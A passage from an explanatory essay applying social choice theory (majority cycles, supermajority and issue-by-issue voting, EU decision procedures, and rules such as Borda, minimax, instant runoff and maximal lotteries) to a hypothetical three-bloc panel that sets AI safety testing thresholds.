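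These results support Mackie's view that groups without a Condorcet winner can still reach orderly decisions. They are also evidence against relying on a stable point to keep a panel's decision from shifting, since committees that had one drifted away from it after repeated votes.

Bianco, Lynch, Miller and Sened tested the uncovered set more directly by calculating it for earlier committee experiments, and found that most outcomes fell inside it. This result is more informative when the set covers little of the space, as it does in a group with a small yolk. With three widely separated blocs, the set may be so large that an outcome inside it would not be very surprising.

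### Counts of cycles in elections

In 2014, Van Deemen reviewed research on cycles in elections and opinion surveys and found cycles in 25 of 265 elections, or 9.4%. This may overstate how common cycles are, because people are more likely to write up an election that has one. Van Deemen concluded that the question was unsettled.

Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, have since examined 253 national elections in 59 countries. They used surveys in which more than 424,000 people rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and turned the ratings into rankings. From these they worked out how each party or candidate would have done against each of the others, which ordinary election results don't show.

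Voter surveys from 212 parliamentary elections showed no majority cycle that prevented a winner. Surveys from 41 presidential elections showed one, in Peru in 2011, which disappeared when the survey was weighted to correct for under-represented groups of voters. Drawing 10,000 new samples from each survey's respondents tested whether cycles had been missed by chance. In 198 of the parliamentary elections, none of these samples contained such a cycle. Cycles lower down the ranking, among parties that all lost to a winner, were nearly as rare. Of the 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates in the data, only five formed a cycle.

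Cycles occasionally occur in large electorates. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, found one in a poll that asked Danes to compare possible prime ministers in pairs. Barbaro and Kurella count only two likely cases in the earlier literature on national elections, Denmark in 1994 and the United States in 2016. They also cite Desai and Kalandrakis, who studied 196 parliamentary elections and found that most had no party that strictly beat all the others, but all had at least one party that no other party beat.

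Barbaro and Kurella attribute the lack of cycles to ideology. People give lower ratings to parties further from their own position on the left–right scale, so they seldom rank a centrist party last. In their data on the Dutch election of 2017, the centre-left party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 respondents to 327, and the VVD beat the Greens by 376 to 368. D66 also beat the Greens, so reversing both of those results would have created a cycle. Only 50 of the 938 respondents ranked the Greens first, the VVD second and D66 last, which was the one order that would have helped to reverse both. Chance was therefore unlikely to produce a cycle, even though both results were very close.

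This evidence settles much of the dispute about national elections, but it has less bearing on a panel that sets several thresholds. Voters choose from a short list of parties, whereas anyone on the panel might propose (5,6.5) or (4.8,7). In 83% of the elections, Barbaro and Kurella needed two or three dimensions to describe how people rated the parties, and there was still a Condorcet winner among the parties on the ballot. The example panel likewise had a Condorcet winner, (5,6), on a shortlist of four proposals, but none among all possible combinations. Ingham makes this objection to earlier election studies that also found no conclusive evidence of cycles. He thinks the theory gives good reason to expect no Condorcet winner for choices such as combinations of tax rates.

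Small groups may also have more cycles than national electorates. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, analysed 10,354 of its non-political polls. He found cycles in 17% of those with at least 10 votes, but in only 2.1% of those with at least 100 and 1.2% of those with at least 300. These polls have little in common with AI safety decisions, so the figures can't be applied to a safety panel, but they do show that a low rate in national elections doesn't guarantee a low rate in a committee.

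### Cycles over language models' answers

A recent result about AI seems to point the opposite way from the election data. Developers often train language models by asking people to compare pairs of answers and then building a reward model that scores each answer. No set of scores can match majority preferences that form a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that as the number of answers grows, the probability of at least one such cycle rapidly approaches 1.

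How often cycles occur depends on how people are assumed to form their rankings. The simplest assumption, known as impartial culture, is that each person independently picks a ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely. If three people do this, their rankings of any three answers can combine in 216 ways, of which 12 form a cycle, so the probability of a cycle is 1 in 18. Thirty answers can be split into ten separate sets of three, so the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)^10, or 44%. With 300 answers, it is at least 99.7%.

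Liu and colleagues also prove a version of the result in which some answers are better than others. Each answer has a weight, and each person builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing from the remaining answers, with heavier answers more likely to be drawn. The proof requires the weights to stay between two fixed positive limits, however many answers there are. If the heaviest weight is ten times the lightest, the worst answer still ranks above the best for one person in eleven on average. Any three answers therefore have at least a fixed minimum chance of forming a cycle, and adding enough answers makes at least one cycle almost certain.

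In both versions, people disagree only because of independent chance. Nobody belongs to a group with a consistent outlook, and the answers have no order that everyone recognises. Political preferences don't look like this. Barbaro and Kurella tested whether each party or candidate was equally likely to appear at every position in people's rankings, and rejected this for 1,422 of 1,429.

The chance of a cycle over thresholds also depends heavily on what we assume about stakeholders' preferences. If three stakeholders ranked 300 possible stringency levels at random, a cycle would be almost certain. If their preferences were single-peaked, there would be no cycles, however many levels they considered. Real stakeholders could fall anywhere between these extremes, especially when they have to set several thresholds together. Finding out would require asking them to rank specific combinations,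 such as strict tests for a few models against lighter tests for most models, and the survey by Schuett and colleagues did not do this.

### Whether discussion prevents cycles

Some theorists expect discussion to make cycles less likely even if people continue to disagree. The political scientist Christian List suggested that discussion can lead people to agree on what a dispute is about. For example, they might come to see the options as lying on one scale, from cautious to permissive, while still preferring different points on it. Their preferences would then be single-peaked, and a majority vote would have a winner.

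List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean (2013) tested this idea with deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens receive balanced information, discuss an issue in small groups and answer the same questions before and after. For each poll, they looked for the ordering of the options that made the largest share of participants' preferences single-peaked. That share tended to rise after deliberation. It rose more on issues that had received little public attention and among participants who seemed to have gained more from the discussion. Participants did not generally come to agree more about which option was best, so growing consensus can't explain the result.

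Ingham doubts that such findings show that deliberation cures cycles. In a related experiment by Farrar and colleagues, deliberation also brought preferences closer to single-peaked, but the group already had a Condorcet winner beforehand. Ingham compares this to testing a remedy on patients who don't have the disease. He would like deliberation tested on groups that initially have no Condorcet winner, particularly where people care about several separate issues.

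He also points out that agreeing on what a dispute is about isn't enough. If everyone on the safety panel agrees that stringency and coverage both matter and should be considered separately, the panel still has two dimensions and no stable point. Members would have to come to see the two thresholds as one question, and discussion could easily add issues instead. For example, small developers might point out that testing costs fall mainly on them, which would add a third issue.

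A rise in the share of single-peaked preferences may not be enough either. With the panel's three original proposals in the order Q, P, R, large developers and public-interest groups already have single-peaked preferences. Together they hold 75 of the 100 votes, not far below the roughly 80% in the Dutch election, yet the proposals form a cycle. The small developers, who hold the other 25 votes, share a single ranking with P last, whereas the Dutch voters who didn't fit the left–right order were divided among several rankings. To break the cycle, discussion would have to change how one of the blocs votes, and its representatives may have instructions that leave them little room to change their minds.

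## Separate votes and supermajorities

The three blocs moved from (5,6) to (5,9.5), then to (10,5.5), and then to no tests. A panel could block the last two steps by barring proposals that change both thresholds at once. Requiring 67 of the 100 votes for any change would also block them, because they had only 60 and 65.

### One threshold at a time

Suppose the panel votes on stringency and coverage separately, and members can amend only the threshold under discussion. Stringency settles at the median, 5. Coverage settles at 8 because large developers and public-interest groups both want it and together have 75 votes. The result is (5,8) regardless of where the panel starts or which threshold it considers first.

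The political scientist Gerald Kramer studied this kind of voting in 1972. According to *Voting on multiple issues* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi, 2019), he showed that an equilibrium exists even among strategic voters if their preferences are continuous, convex and separable. Preferences are convex if a voter who prefers each of two proposals to the status quo also prefers any mixture of them. They are separable if the value a voter wants on one scale doesn't depend on the value chosen on the other. Preferences based on distance meet all three conditions.

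In 1979 Kenneth Shepsle called such outcomes structure-induced equilibria, because the rules of the institution make them stable. His main examples were committees of the US Congress. Each committee has its own subject, and if amendments to its bills must stay on that subject, the legislature in effect decides one issue at a time.

Without the rule, (5,8) would not be stable. If the panel could change both numbers together, (4,6.5) would beat it by 65 votes to 35, because both large and small developers are closer to (4,6.5). It is 2.5 steps from the large developers' ideal, compared with 3 for (5,8), and 4.61 steps from the small developers' ideal, compared with 6. In *Majority rule outcomes and the structure of debate*, Feld and Grofman (1988) recommend separate votes partly because they always find a Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise produce a result that people can defend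 one issue at a time. They also observe that members are unlikely to notice when a majority would prefer some other combination.

Large and small developers might trade votes. Small developers would vote for a stringency of 4 and large developers for a coverage of 6.5, which would produce (4,6.5) without any joint proposal. But each side would gain by breaking the deal. Large developers would rather have (4,8), which they get by accepting the small developers' help on stringency and then voting for a coverage of 8. Small developers would rather have (5,6.5). The bloc that votes first therefore needs some assurance that the other will keep its promise, and a panel has no court to enforce such promises.

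When each bloc prefers outcomes closer to its ideal point, taking the median on each scale still stops any single bloc from gaining by misreporting that point. But a coalition can now gain by misreporting together, which it could not do on one scale, because its members can concede on one threshold in return for a gain on the other.

### When views on one threshold depend on the other

Separable preferences are a strong assumption for stringency and coverage. Suppose small developers can bear only a certain total burden. They still want a stringency of 5 if coverage is 2, but they want stringency to fall by one step for every two steps of extra coverage, so at a coverage of 8 they want a stringency of 2.

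If the panel votes on coverage first, it chooses 8. Small developers then join large developers in voting for a stringency of 2, and the result is (2,8). If the panel votes on stringency first, and small developers vote as though coverage will be the 2 they hope for, the median stringency is 5 and the panel ends at (5,8). Small developers have helped to adopt tests that they consider much too strict for a coverage of 8. They could avoid this by correctly predicting the coverage vote. Public-interest groups would gain from voting on stringency first and saying little about coverage.

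Separate votes don't have to come in sequence. *Majority Voting in Multidimensional Policy Spaces* compares a fixed sequence with a procedure named after Kramer and Shepsle, in which a combination is an equilibrium if each of its values is the majority's choice given the others. When preferences aren't separable, everyone may prefer another combination to the equilibrium. Suppose tests can be strict or light, and can apply to a few models or to all. Every bloc likes strict tests for a few models best and light tests for all models second. All think strict tests for all models would cost too much and light tests for a few would achieve nothing. If the current policy is light tests for all, changing either threshold alone would make every bloc worse off, so the panel keeps that policy, although all 100 votes would favour changing both.

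### Choosing the scales

The panel could instead set the total burden (stringency plus coverage) first and then the balance (stringency minus coverage). Two answers still determine a policy, but the medians now produce a different one. The blocs' ideal totals are 10, 16 and 7, so the median is 10. Their ideal balances are −6, 0 and 3, so the median is 0. The panel therefore adopts (5,5).

| Questions put to the vote | Median answers | Result |
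|---|---|---|
| Stringency; coverage | 5; 8 | (5,8) |
| Stringency + coverage; stringency − coverage | 10; 0 | (5,5) |
| 2 × stringency + coverage; stringency − 2 × coverage | 12; −8 | (3.2,5.6) |

Feld and Grofman show that such redefinitions can move the result only a limited distance if the new scales are at right angles to each other. With m scales, the result is always at most √m times the yolk's radius from the yolk's centre, which is 2.62 steps for the panel. Across all possible pairs of questions, stringency falls between 3.2 and 6.8 and coverage between 5 and 8. Feld and Grofman think the differences will often be too small to fight over, but they have in mind groups with a small yolk, and the yolk of a panel of three blocs isn't small.

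The US Congress made a change of this kind in 1974. It had been voting on spending requests one at a time, so the total was their sum. Under the new law, it voted on the total first and then on how to divide it. Gershkov and colleagues ask when such a change leaves voters better off, measured by the average squared distance from their ideal points. They find that if voters' ideals on the two issues follow the same distribution, voting on the total and then the difference is often better than voting on the original issues. If the ideals are also independent and follow a log-concave distribution (roughly, one with a single cluster), some such procedure achieves at least 88% of the best possible welfare. These results hold in the limit of infinitely many voters. For the three blocs, (5,8) and (5,5) tie on this measure, with an average squared distance of 15.75.

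Members who can predict these results will argue about the questions as hard as they would have argued about the thresholds. Riker's core objection to the whole approach was that if rules produce stable outcomes, a preference between outcomes becomes a preference between rules, and a majority vote on the rules can cycle too. The results of the three pairs of questions in the table form such a cycle. The panel prefers the first pair's result to the second's by 75 votes to 25, the second's to the third's by 60 to 40, and the third's to the first's by 65 to 35. Feld and Grofman say that with three voters, the set of results from all possible pairs of scales always contains cycles, and they conjecture the same for any number of voters.

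Riker (1982), in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*, calls institutions "congealed tastes" and "unstable constants", but still considers them the right subject for political scientists. In practice, institutions last longer than the objection suggests, because organisations often require more than a simple majority to change their procedures, members who try and fail to change them may lose standing, and the old procedure stays in force in the meantime. A panel can also fix its questions before anyone knows where the blocs stand. These safeguards make the choice of questions harder to reopen, but they don't make it neutral.

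### Requiring more than half the votes

Under a supermajority requirement, members can still propose any combination of thresholds, but fewer coalitions can adopt one. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, showed that if voters have continuous and convex preferences over d thresholds, a stable combination is guaranteed when a change needs more than d/(d+1) of the votes. No lower requirement guarantees one. On a panel with 100 votes, a change would therefore need at least 67 votes for two thresholds, 76 for three, and 86 for six.

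The reason is that large coalitions overlap. With two scales and a requirement above two-thirds, each coalition able to act leaves out less than a third of the votes, so any three of them share a voter. If the proposals that could defeat the status quo surrounded it, three of them would form a triangle with the status quo inside or on its edge. The voter shared by the three coalitions backing them would prefer all three corners to the status quo. Because that voter's preferences are convex, they would also prefer every mixture of the corners to the status quo. But the status quo is one of those mixtures, and no voter can prefer it to itself. The proposals that defeat a point therefore never surround it, so at least one point must be stable, as in Crès and Tvede's proof about undecided voters. With d scales, surrounding a point can take d + 1 proposals, which gives the fraction d/(d + 1).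 At exactly two-thirds the argument fails, because any two of three equal blocs could act together, and blocs placed like those on the panel would cycle again.

For the panel's actual blocs, the effect of a requirement depends on which of them can still act together.

| Votes required | Coalitions able to act | Stable combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 51 to 60 | Any two blocs | None |
| 61 to 65 | Large developers with either other bloc | Only (2,8) |
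| 66 to 75 | Large developers with public-interest groups | Every point from (2,8) to (8,8) |
| 76 to 100 | All three together | Every point in the triangle between the ideals |

A modest requirement of 61 votes gives large developers their preferred outcome, (2,8). Although the rule counts all votes equally, no change can pass without large developers, because public-interest groups and small developers have only 60 votes between them. The other blocs therefore can't move the panel from (2,8), while large developers can find a partner to move it from any other point.

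When a change needs 67 votes, large developers and public-interest groups are the only pair of blocs that can pass it. They agree that coverage should be 8 but disagree about stringency, so every point between (2,8) and (8,8) is stable. They can ignore small developers, whose 25 votes are too few to block a change and are never needed to pass one. Under simple majority voting, either of the larger blocs might need small developers' support. A 67-vote requirement protects only minorities with at least 34 votes, despite the reputation supermajorities have for protecting minorities. Protecting small developers would take a 76-vote requirement, which gives each bloc a veto. The section after next covers that case.

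### The 64% rule

Greenberg's requirement approaches unanimity as the number of thresholds grows, because it has to work for every arrangement of voters. Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, show that a much lower requirement is enough if voters are sufficiently alike. They restrict both individual preferences and how preferences vary across the population. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) relax these conditions and prove that the mean voter's favourite outcome is unbeatable under a 64% rule.

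With distance-based preferences, the people who would gain from moving away from the mean ideal point all lie on one side of some line through it. The theorem limits how many people can be on one side. If ideal points are spread evenly over a convex region, one without dents or holes, the largest possible share is

1 − (d/(d+1))^d

for d scales. The share rises with d but never passes 1 − 1/e, or 63.2%, which is why 64% is always enough. That upper limit also holds for other log-concave distributions, such as a bell curve, in which ideal points thin out in every direction from a single cluster.

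| Scales | Greenberg's requirement: more than | Largest share wanting to leave the mean, if ideals are evenly spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 75% | 57.8% |
| 6 | 85.7% | 60.3% |
| No limit | approaches 100% | approaches 63.2% |

The safety panel doesn't meet the condition, because its members form three clusters with nobody between them. Its mean ideal point, weighted by votes, is (4.85,6.5), and large developers and public-interest groups would replace that with (4.85,8) by 75 votes to 25. A 64-vote requirement does produce a stable point on this panel, but that point is the large developers' ideal. The 64% rule suits a consultation of thousands of people with varied opinions better than a committee of organised interests, and even in a consultation that size someone would have to check that opinions aren't polarised.

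### The default persists

No point is stable when the panel decides by simple majority on two scales. Requiring 67 votes makes a great many points stable, and the starting position largely determines which one the panel ends up with. The rule protects lax and strict thresholds equally. If the current policy is (2,8), public-interest groups and small developers would like stricter tests but have only 60 votes. If it is (8,8), large and small developers would like lighter tests but have only 65.

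This matters for AI because the facts behind a threshold can change quickly. A panel that adopted light tests when models were weak might keep them for years after most of its members wanted stricter ones. It might also keep an expensive test after most members had concluded from better evidence that the danger was small.

When the starting point isn't stable, some changes can pass, but the starting point doesn't determine which one will. From (5,6), large developers and public-interest groups would both accept any combination with coverage of 8 and stringency between about 4.4 and 5.6. From no tests, they would both accept coverage of 8 with any stringency from 2 to 8. Whoever makes the proposal can choose from that range, much like the setter who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

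The panel could also apply the supermajority requirement in just one direction. Suppose it votes only on stringency, and needs 67 votes to lower the threshold but a simple majority to raise it. As under the cautious median rule, the two developer blocs couldn't lower a threshold of 8 with their 65 votes, but public-interest groups and small developers could raise the threshold from 2 to 5 with their 60. Unlike a symmetrical supermajority, which favours whichever threshold was set first, this rule openly favours caution.

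Sometimes a group can't keep the default and has to vote until it agrees. *Repeated Voting with Complete Information* (Kwiek, 2012) models a committee that chooses between two options and votes again whenever neither reaches the required share, with each delay leaving its members worse off. In this model, a supermajority rule shifts the power to choose from the median voter to more extreme voters. A panel that raised its required share to force a broad compromise might therefore benefit its least flexible members most.

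### Changing the EU's compute threshold

The effect of a supermajority requirement depends heavily on which decision it applies to, as the EU's compute threshold of 10^25 operations shows. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, exceeding this threshold creates only a presumption about a model's capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

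The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation of 8 July that amended the AI Act, left the figure unchanged and kept the procedure for altering it. The Commission can amend the threshold by a delegated act, which changes details of a law under powers the legislators have given the Commission. It notifies Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The new figure takes effect if neither objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.

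Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets the majorities. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, which is 361 of 720, so an absence has the same effect as a vote for the Commission's figure. The Council needs a qualified majority, which is usually at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Each institution can accept or block the figure but cannot amend it.

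So the high requirement in the Council protects the Commission's new number rather than the existing one. The safety panel's rule would also favor new thresholds if a regulator could change them unless 67 votes were cast against the change. Starting from (5,8), the regulator could raise stringency to 8 despite 65 votes against, or lower it to 2 despite 60. The Commission has less freedom than this regulator because Parliament alone can block a change, and because either Parliament or the Council can revoke the Commission's power. That power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the period ends.

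Legislators can also change the threshold by amending the AI Act, as they amended other parts of it in 2026. The Commission would normally have to propose the amendment, and Parliament and the Council would both have to approve it. If they couldn't agree, the threshold would stay at 10^25. So the same disagreement between governments can preserve the old threshold or allow a new one to take effect, depending on which legal route the Commission takes. If developers keep using more computation to train their models, an unchanged threshold will cover more models each year.

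### Modified crops and glyphosate

The EU has a fallback for when member states reach no qualified majority for or against a decision on genetically modified crops or pesticides. The Commission drafts the decision, and a committee of member-state representatives votes on it. A qualified majority in favour adopts the draft, and one against blocks it. If there is neither, the draft goes to an appeal committee, and if that committee is also deadlocked, the Commission may decide for itself.

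EU governments have usually deadlocked on genetically modified crops. They have repeatedly failed to reach a qualified majority for or against imports for food and animal feed, and the Commission has then authorised the imports. In February 2014, the Council voted on whether farmers could grow an insect-resistant maize known as 1507. Of the 28 member states, 19 opposed authorisation and only five supported it, but under the weighted votes then in use, the 19 fell short of a qualified majority. The decision passed to the Commission, which left the maize unauthorised for years.

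The vote on glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller, followed the same course. The Commission proposed renewing its approval for ten years, relying on an opinion from the European Food Safety Authority. On 13 October 2023, the committee reached no majority to adopt or reject the proposal (European Commission, 2023). The appeal committee also deadlocked in November. Food Safety News' *EU Commission to renew glyphosate approval after vote deadlock* (2023) lists eight countries that supported renewal, including Spain, Poland and Sweden, and three that opposed it (Austria, Croatia and Luxembourg). Germany, France, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands abstained.

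The abstentions kept either side from representing 65% of the EU's population, since Germany, France and Italy alone have nearly half of it. If only votes for and against had counted, renewal would have won easily. In 2017 the Commission had proposed counting votes that way in the appeal committee, to discourage governments from abstaining on sensitive questions, but abstentions still counted in 2023.

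Glyphosate's approval was due to expire on 15 December 2023, but the Commission renewed it for ten years with new restrictions. DW's *EU extends approval of the weedkiller glyphosate by 10 years* (2023) reports that these included a ban on using it to dry crops before harvest. Member states kept the right to restrict its use on their own territory. The year before, governments had also been unable to agree on a temporary extension, and S&P Global (2022) reported that this left the Commission free to go ahead.

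This arrangement may have suited the governments that abstained, since the Commission took responsibility for an unpopular decision. It also means that a high voting requirement doesn't necessarily keep things as they are. The existing approval was about to lapse, which would have amounted to a ban. The deadlock led to neither a ban nor an unchanged approval, because the law gave the Commission the final decision.

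The compute threshold doesn't go through these committees, but other AI rules can. For example, the amended AI Act lets the Commission impose common rules through the same committee procedure if it finds a code of practice on labelling AI-generated content inadequate. If governments couldn't agree to support or oppose those rules, the decision might again be left to the Commission.

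## Rules that choose a winner when the majority cycles

When EU governments deadlock on a pesticide, the decision passes to the Commission. A panel that doesn't want to hand its decision to someone else can agree in advance on a voting rule that picks a winner even when the majority cycles. Under most such rules, every voter ranks all the proposals.

The panel overrides a majority whichever of P, Q and R it picks. Q beats P by a margin of 20 votes (60 to 40), R beats Q by 30 (65 to 35) and P beats R by 50 (75 to 25). The rules differ mainly in which of these majorities they override.

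### The Borda count

Jean-Charles de Borda, a French mathematician and contemporary of Condorcet, proposed giving an option one point for each rival that a voter ranks below it. With three proposals, each voter's first choice gets two points and their second choice gets one. P therefore wins with 2 × 40 + 35 = 115 points, while Q gets 2 × 35 + 25 = 95 and R gets 2 × 25 + 40 = 90.

*Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, Dong and Peters, 2024) defines a proposal's Borda score as the sum of its margins, which gives the same ranking. P wins one contest by 50 and loses the other by 20, for a total of 30. The totals for Q and R are −10 and −20. So the Borda count includes the weakest majority, Q's over P, but P's larger victory over R outweighs it.

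The Borda count, which here gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for last, can fail to elect a Condorcet winner. If three voters rank x, y, z and two rank y, z, x, a majority likes x best, but y wins by 7 points to 6.

The rule's main weakness is that the result depends on which other proposals are on the list. Suppose somebody adds a proposal T at (8,5.5), with slightly stricter tests than Q and slightly narrower coverage. T is further than Q from all three ideal points, and each bloc ranks it directly below Q. With four proposals, a first choice earns three points.

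| Proposal | Large developers (40) | Public-interest groups (35) | Small developers (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 120 | 35 | 0 | 155 |
| Q | 40 | 105 | 50 | 195 |
| R | 80 | 0 | 75 | 155 |
| T | 0 | 70 | 25 | 95 |

Q now wins, although nobody has changed how they rank P, Q and R. Q gains a point from each of the 100 votes because all of them rank it above T, while P gains points only from large developers. Public-interest groups, who like Q best, would have good reason to submit T. Feld and Grofman (1988), in *The Borda count in n-dimensional issue space*, recommend the rule only where the set of alternatives is unambiguous. A panel that lets anyone propose a pair of numbers doesn't meet that condition.

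Under the Borda count, voters never gain by abstaining, because an extra vote always helps the options it ranks higher relative to those it ranks lower. The Borda count also satisfies population consistency, which means that if two separate groups of voters choose the same option, they will still choose it when their votes are combined.

### Dropping the weakest majority

Three other rules look at the pairwise results and, on this panel, all override Q's 60 to 40 majority over P.

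Minimax chooses the option whose worst defeat is smallest. P's worst defeat is by 20 votes, Q's by 30 and R's by 50, so P wins. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2023) describes the minimax winner as the option closest to being a Condorcet winner. P would become one if 21 more people who liked it best voted, whereas Q would need 31 and R 51.

Ranked pairs accepts majorities one at a time, starting with the largest margin, and skips any that would complete a cycle. It accepts P over R and then R over Q. Together these rank P above Q, so it skips Q over P. The final ranking is P, R, Q.

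Kemeny's rule scores every possible ranking of the proposals by adding up the number of votes that agree with it on each pair, then chooses the ranking with the highest score. Here that is P, R, Q, which scores 75 + 65 + 40 = 180. The next best is Q, P, R, with 170.

With three options, these rules always agree except in how they break ties. Brandt and colleagues note that they match Condorcet's 1785 proposal, which was to keep the two largest majorities and drop the smallest.

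P wins only because R, a losing option, is on the list. Without R, Q would beat P by 60 to 40. Any rule that follows the majority between two options has this problem in a cycle, because every possible winner loses to one of the other options and would lose outright if the third were withdrawn. Holliday and Pacuit therefore use a weaker condition, immunity to spoilers, under which adding a losing option must not unseat an option that would otherwise have won and that beats the added option in a two-way vote. The condition allows R to unseat Q because R beats Q in a two-way vote. Minimax satisfies immunity to spoilers for any number of options, but the Borda count does not.

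With three options, a voter also never gets a better result by abstaining under minimax. With four, Brandt and colleagues report that no single-winner rule can guarantee this if it always picks the Condorcet winner when one exists. The smallest cases in which abstaining helps need 12 voters. These rules also lack population consistency, so an option can win in two separate groups but lose when they are combined. In an example from their paper, six voters are split evenly among the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Suppose the rule picks a. In a separate group of three, two voters rank a, c, b and one ranks c, a, b, so a wins there too. But among all nine voters, c beats both a and b by 5 to 4, so the rule must choose c. If the rule had picked b or c from the six, the same argument would work with the names changed.

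The three rules respond differently to clones, which are near copies that every voter ranks next to each other. Kemeny's rule still chooses P after somebody adds T, an inferior copy of Q. But if the list also includes U at (9,5), another inferior copy that every bloc ranks directly below T, the rule chooses R. It does so even though 75 votes rank R below P. Keeping P at the top would mean overriding the majorities for Q, T and U over P, whose margins of 20 each total 60. Choosing R means overriding only P's majority over R, which has a margin of 50.

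Copies can also change the minimax winner if voters disagree about them. Suppose the list contains three versions of P that differ only in detail, and members' opinions on the details cut across the blocs and form an almost symmetrical cycle. Each version then loses to another by at least 66 votes to 34. That is worse than Q's defeat by R, so Q wins. Ranked pairs would choose a version of P in this case, and would still choose P if T and U were added. According to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023), ranked pairs always resists clones, while Kemeny's rule and the Borda count don't.

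### Instant runoff

Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, transfers each of those votes to the voter's next choice, and repeats this until one option has a majority. P starts with 40 first choices, Q with 35 and R with 25. The panel eliminates R, so the small developers' votes pass to Q, which beats P by 60 to 40.

So instant runoff upholds the weakest majority, the one that minimax drops. It overrides R's 65 to 35 majority over Q because it eliminates R before the two can be compared head to head.

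It can also leave voters worse off for voting. Large developers get Q, their last choice. If 16 of their 40 votes had not been cast, P would have had only 24 first choices and the panel would have eliminated it instead of R. The remaining 24 votes would have passed to R, which would have beaten Q 49 to 35. This problem can arise even when the options lie on a single scale. *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences* (2026) finds in simulated elections that voters near the ends of the scale have a particular incentive to abstain. Rules that always choose the Condorcet winner don't have this problem when preferences are single-peaked.

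Compromises do badly under instant runoff too. If the panel added (5,6) to its three proposals, that combination would be the Condorcet winner but no bloc's first choice, so the panel would eliminate it first and adopt Q. All the rules described above would choose (5,6). Holliday and Pacuit cite the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, and Alaska's 2022 special election for the US House as real cases in which a losing candidate changed the result of an instant runoff.

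Cloning is less of a danger because a proposal listed twice doesn't lose support. When the panel eliminates one copy, its votes pass to the other.

### Maximal lotteries

A panel can also choose a proposal at random, with probabilities that depend on the size of the majorities. A maximal lottery sets these probabilities so that no fixed proposal beats the lottery on average. For the three proposals, the probabilities are 30% for P, 50% for Q and 20% for R.

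To check this, suppose somebody offers to replace the result of the draw with P. If the draw produced Q, which happens half the time, the panel would prefer to keep Q by a margin of 20. If it produced R, the panel would prefer P by 50. The average margin in favour of the lottery is

- against P: 0.5 × 20 − 0.2 × 50 = 0
- against Q: 0.2 × 30 − 0.3 × 20 = 0
- against R: 0.3 × 50 − 0.5 × 30 = 0

In a cycle of three, each proposal's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Q is the most likely outcome because the margin between P and R is the largest. R is the only proposal that beats Q, and it can't have a high probability when P beats it so heavily.

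For longer lists, the calculation treats the choice as a game between two players. Each picks a proposal, and the player whose proposal has majority support over the other's wins points equal to the margin. The lottery is the best mixed strategy in this game. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that the lottery is unique except when there are some kinds of ties, and that it can be found with linear programming, a standard method. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it.

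Lanctot and colleagues find that maximal lotteries choose a Condorcet winner if there is one, resist clones and have population consistency, a combination that no deterministic rule can have. For example, adding T to the panel's list would leave the probabilities for P, Q and R unchanged, whereas adding a copy of P changed the odds when the panel drew the order of its votes by lot.

However, a small change in voting weights can change the lottery drastically. Suppose large developers had 49 votes, public-interest groups 35 and small developers 16. The probabilities would be 30% for P, 68% for Q and 2% for R. If two votes moved from small to large developers, P would narrowly beat Q and still beat R, so its probability would jump to 100%.

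### Maximal lotteries for ranking AI agents

Researchers now use the same idea to compare AI systems. Lanctot and colleagues treat each task as a voter whose ballot ranks the systems by their performance on that task. Many leaderboards instead give each system a single score, so their rankings cannot contain cycles.

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, applied maximal lotteries to data from LMArena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. They grouped the votes by prompt language. The ordinary maximal lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model on average but a much weaker one in some languages. Their alternative, a robust lottery, maximises its lowest win rate across the language groups, and it spread its probability over four models from different companies.

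*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* estimates a separate lottery for each context, such as a task or user group, and counts every system with a positive probability as a winner. An evaluator can use this set of winners without drawing one system at random, for instance as a shortlist. The safety panel needs a single threshold, and the set here contains all three proposals, so the panel would still have to draw one.

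### Should a safety panel draw lots?

The case for a lottery is strongest when the blocs have equal votes. The cycle is then symmetrical, so any deterministic rule that treats all votes alike and all proposals alike must produce a three-way tie. If the chair breaks the tie, she chooses the threshold. Breaking it alphabetically favours P for no good reason. A lottery gives each proposal a one-in-three chance and gives no participant control over the result.

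A lottery can be useful even when there is no tie, as with 40, 35 and 25 votes. Minimax chooses P because a margin of 20 is smaller than one of 30, which may seem a weak reason for public-interest groups and small developers to lose every time the panel faces the same dispute. Over many similar decisions, a lottery would sometimes give each bloc its first choice.

A safety threshold may last for years, though, and developers have to prepare for it. Until the draw, they would know only that stringency would be 4 or 7 and coverage 4, 6 or 8. People exposed to the risk might also reasonably object that chance had set their level of protection, especially if the draw produced the lighter tests.

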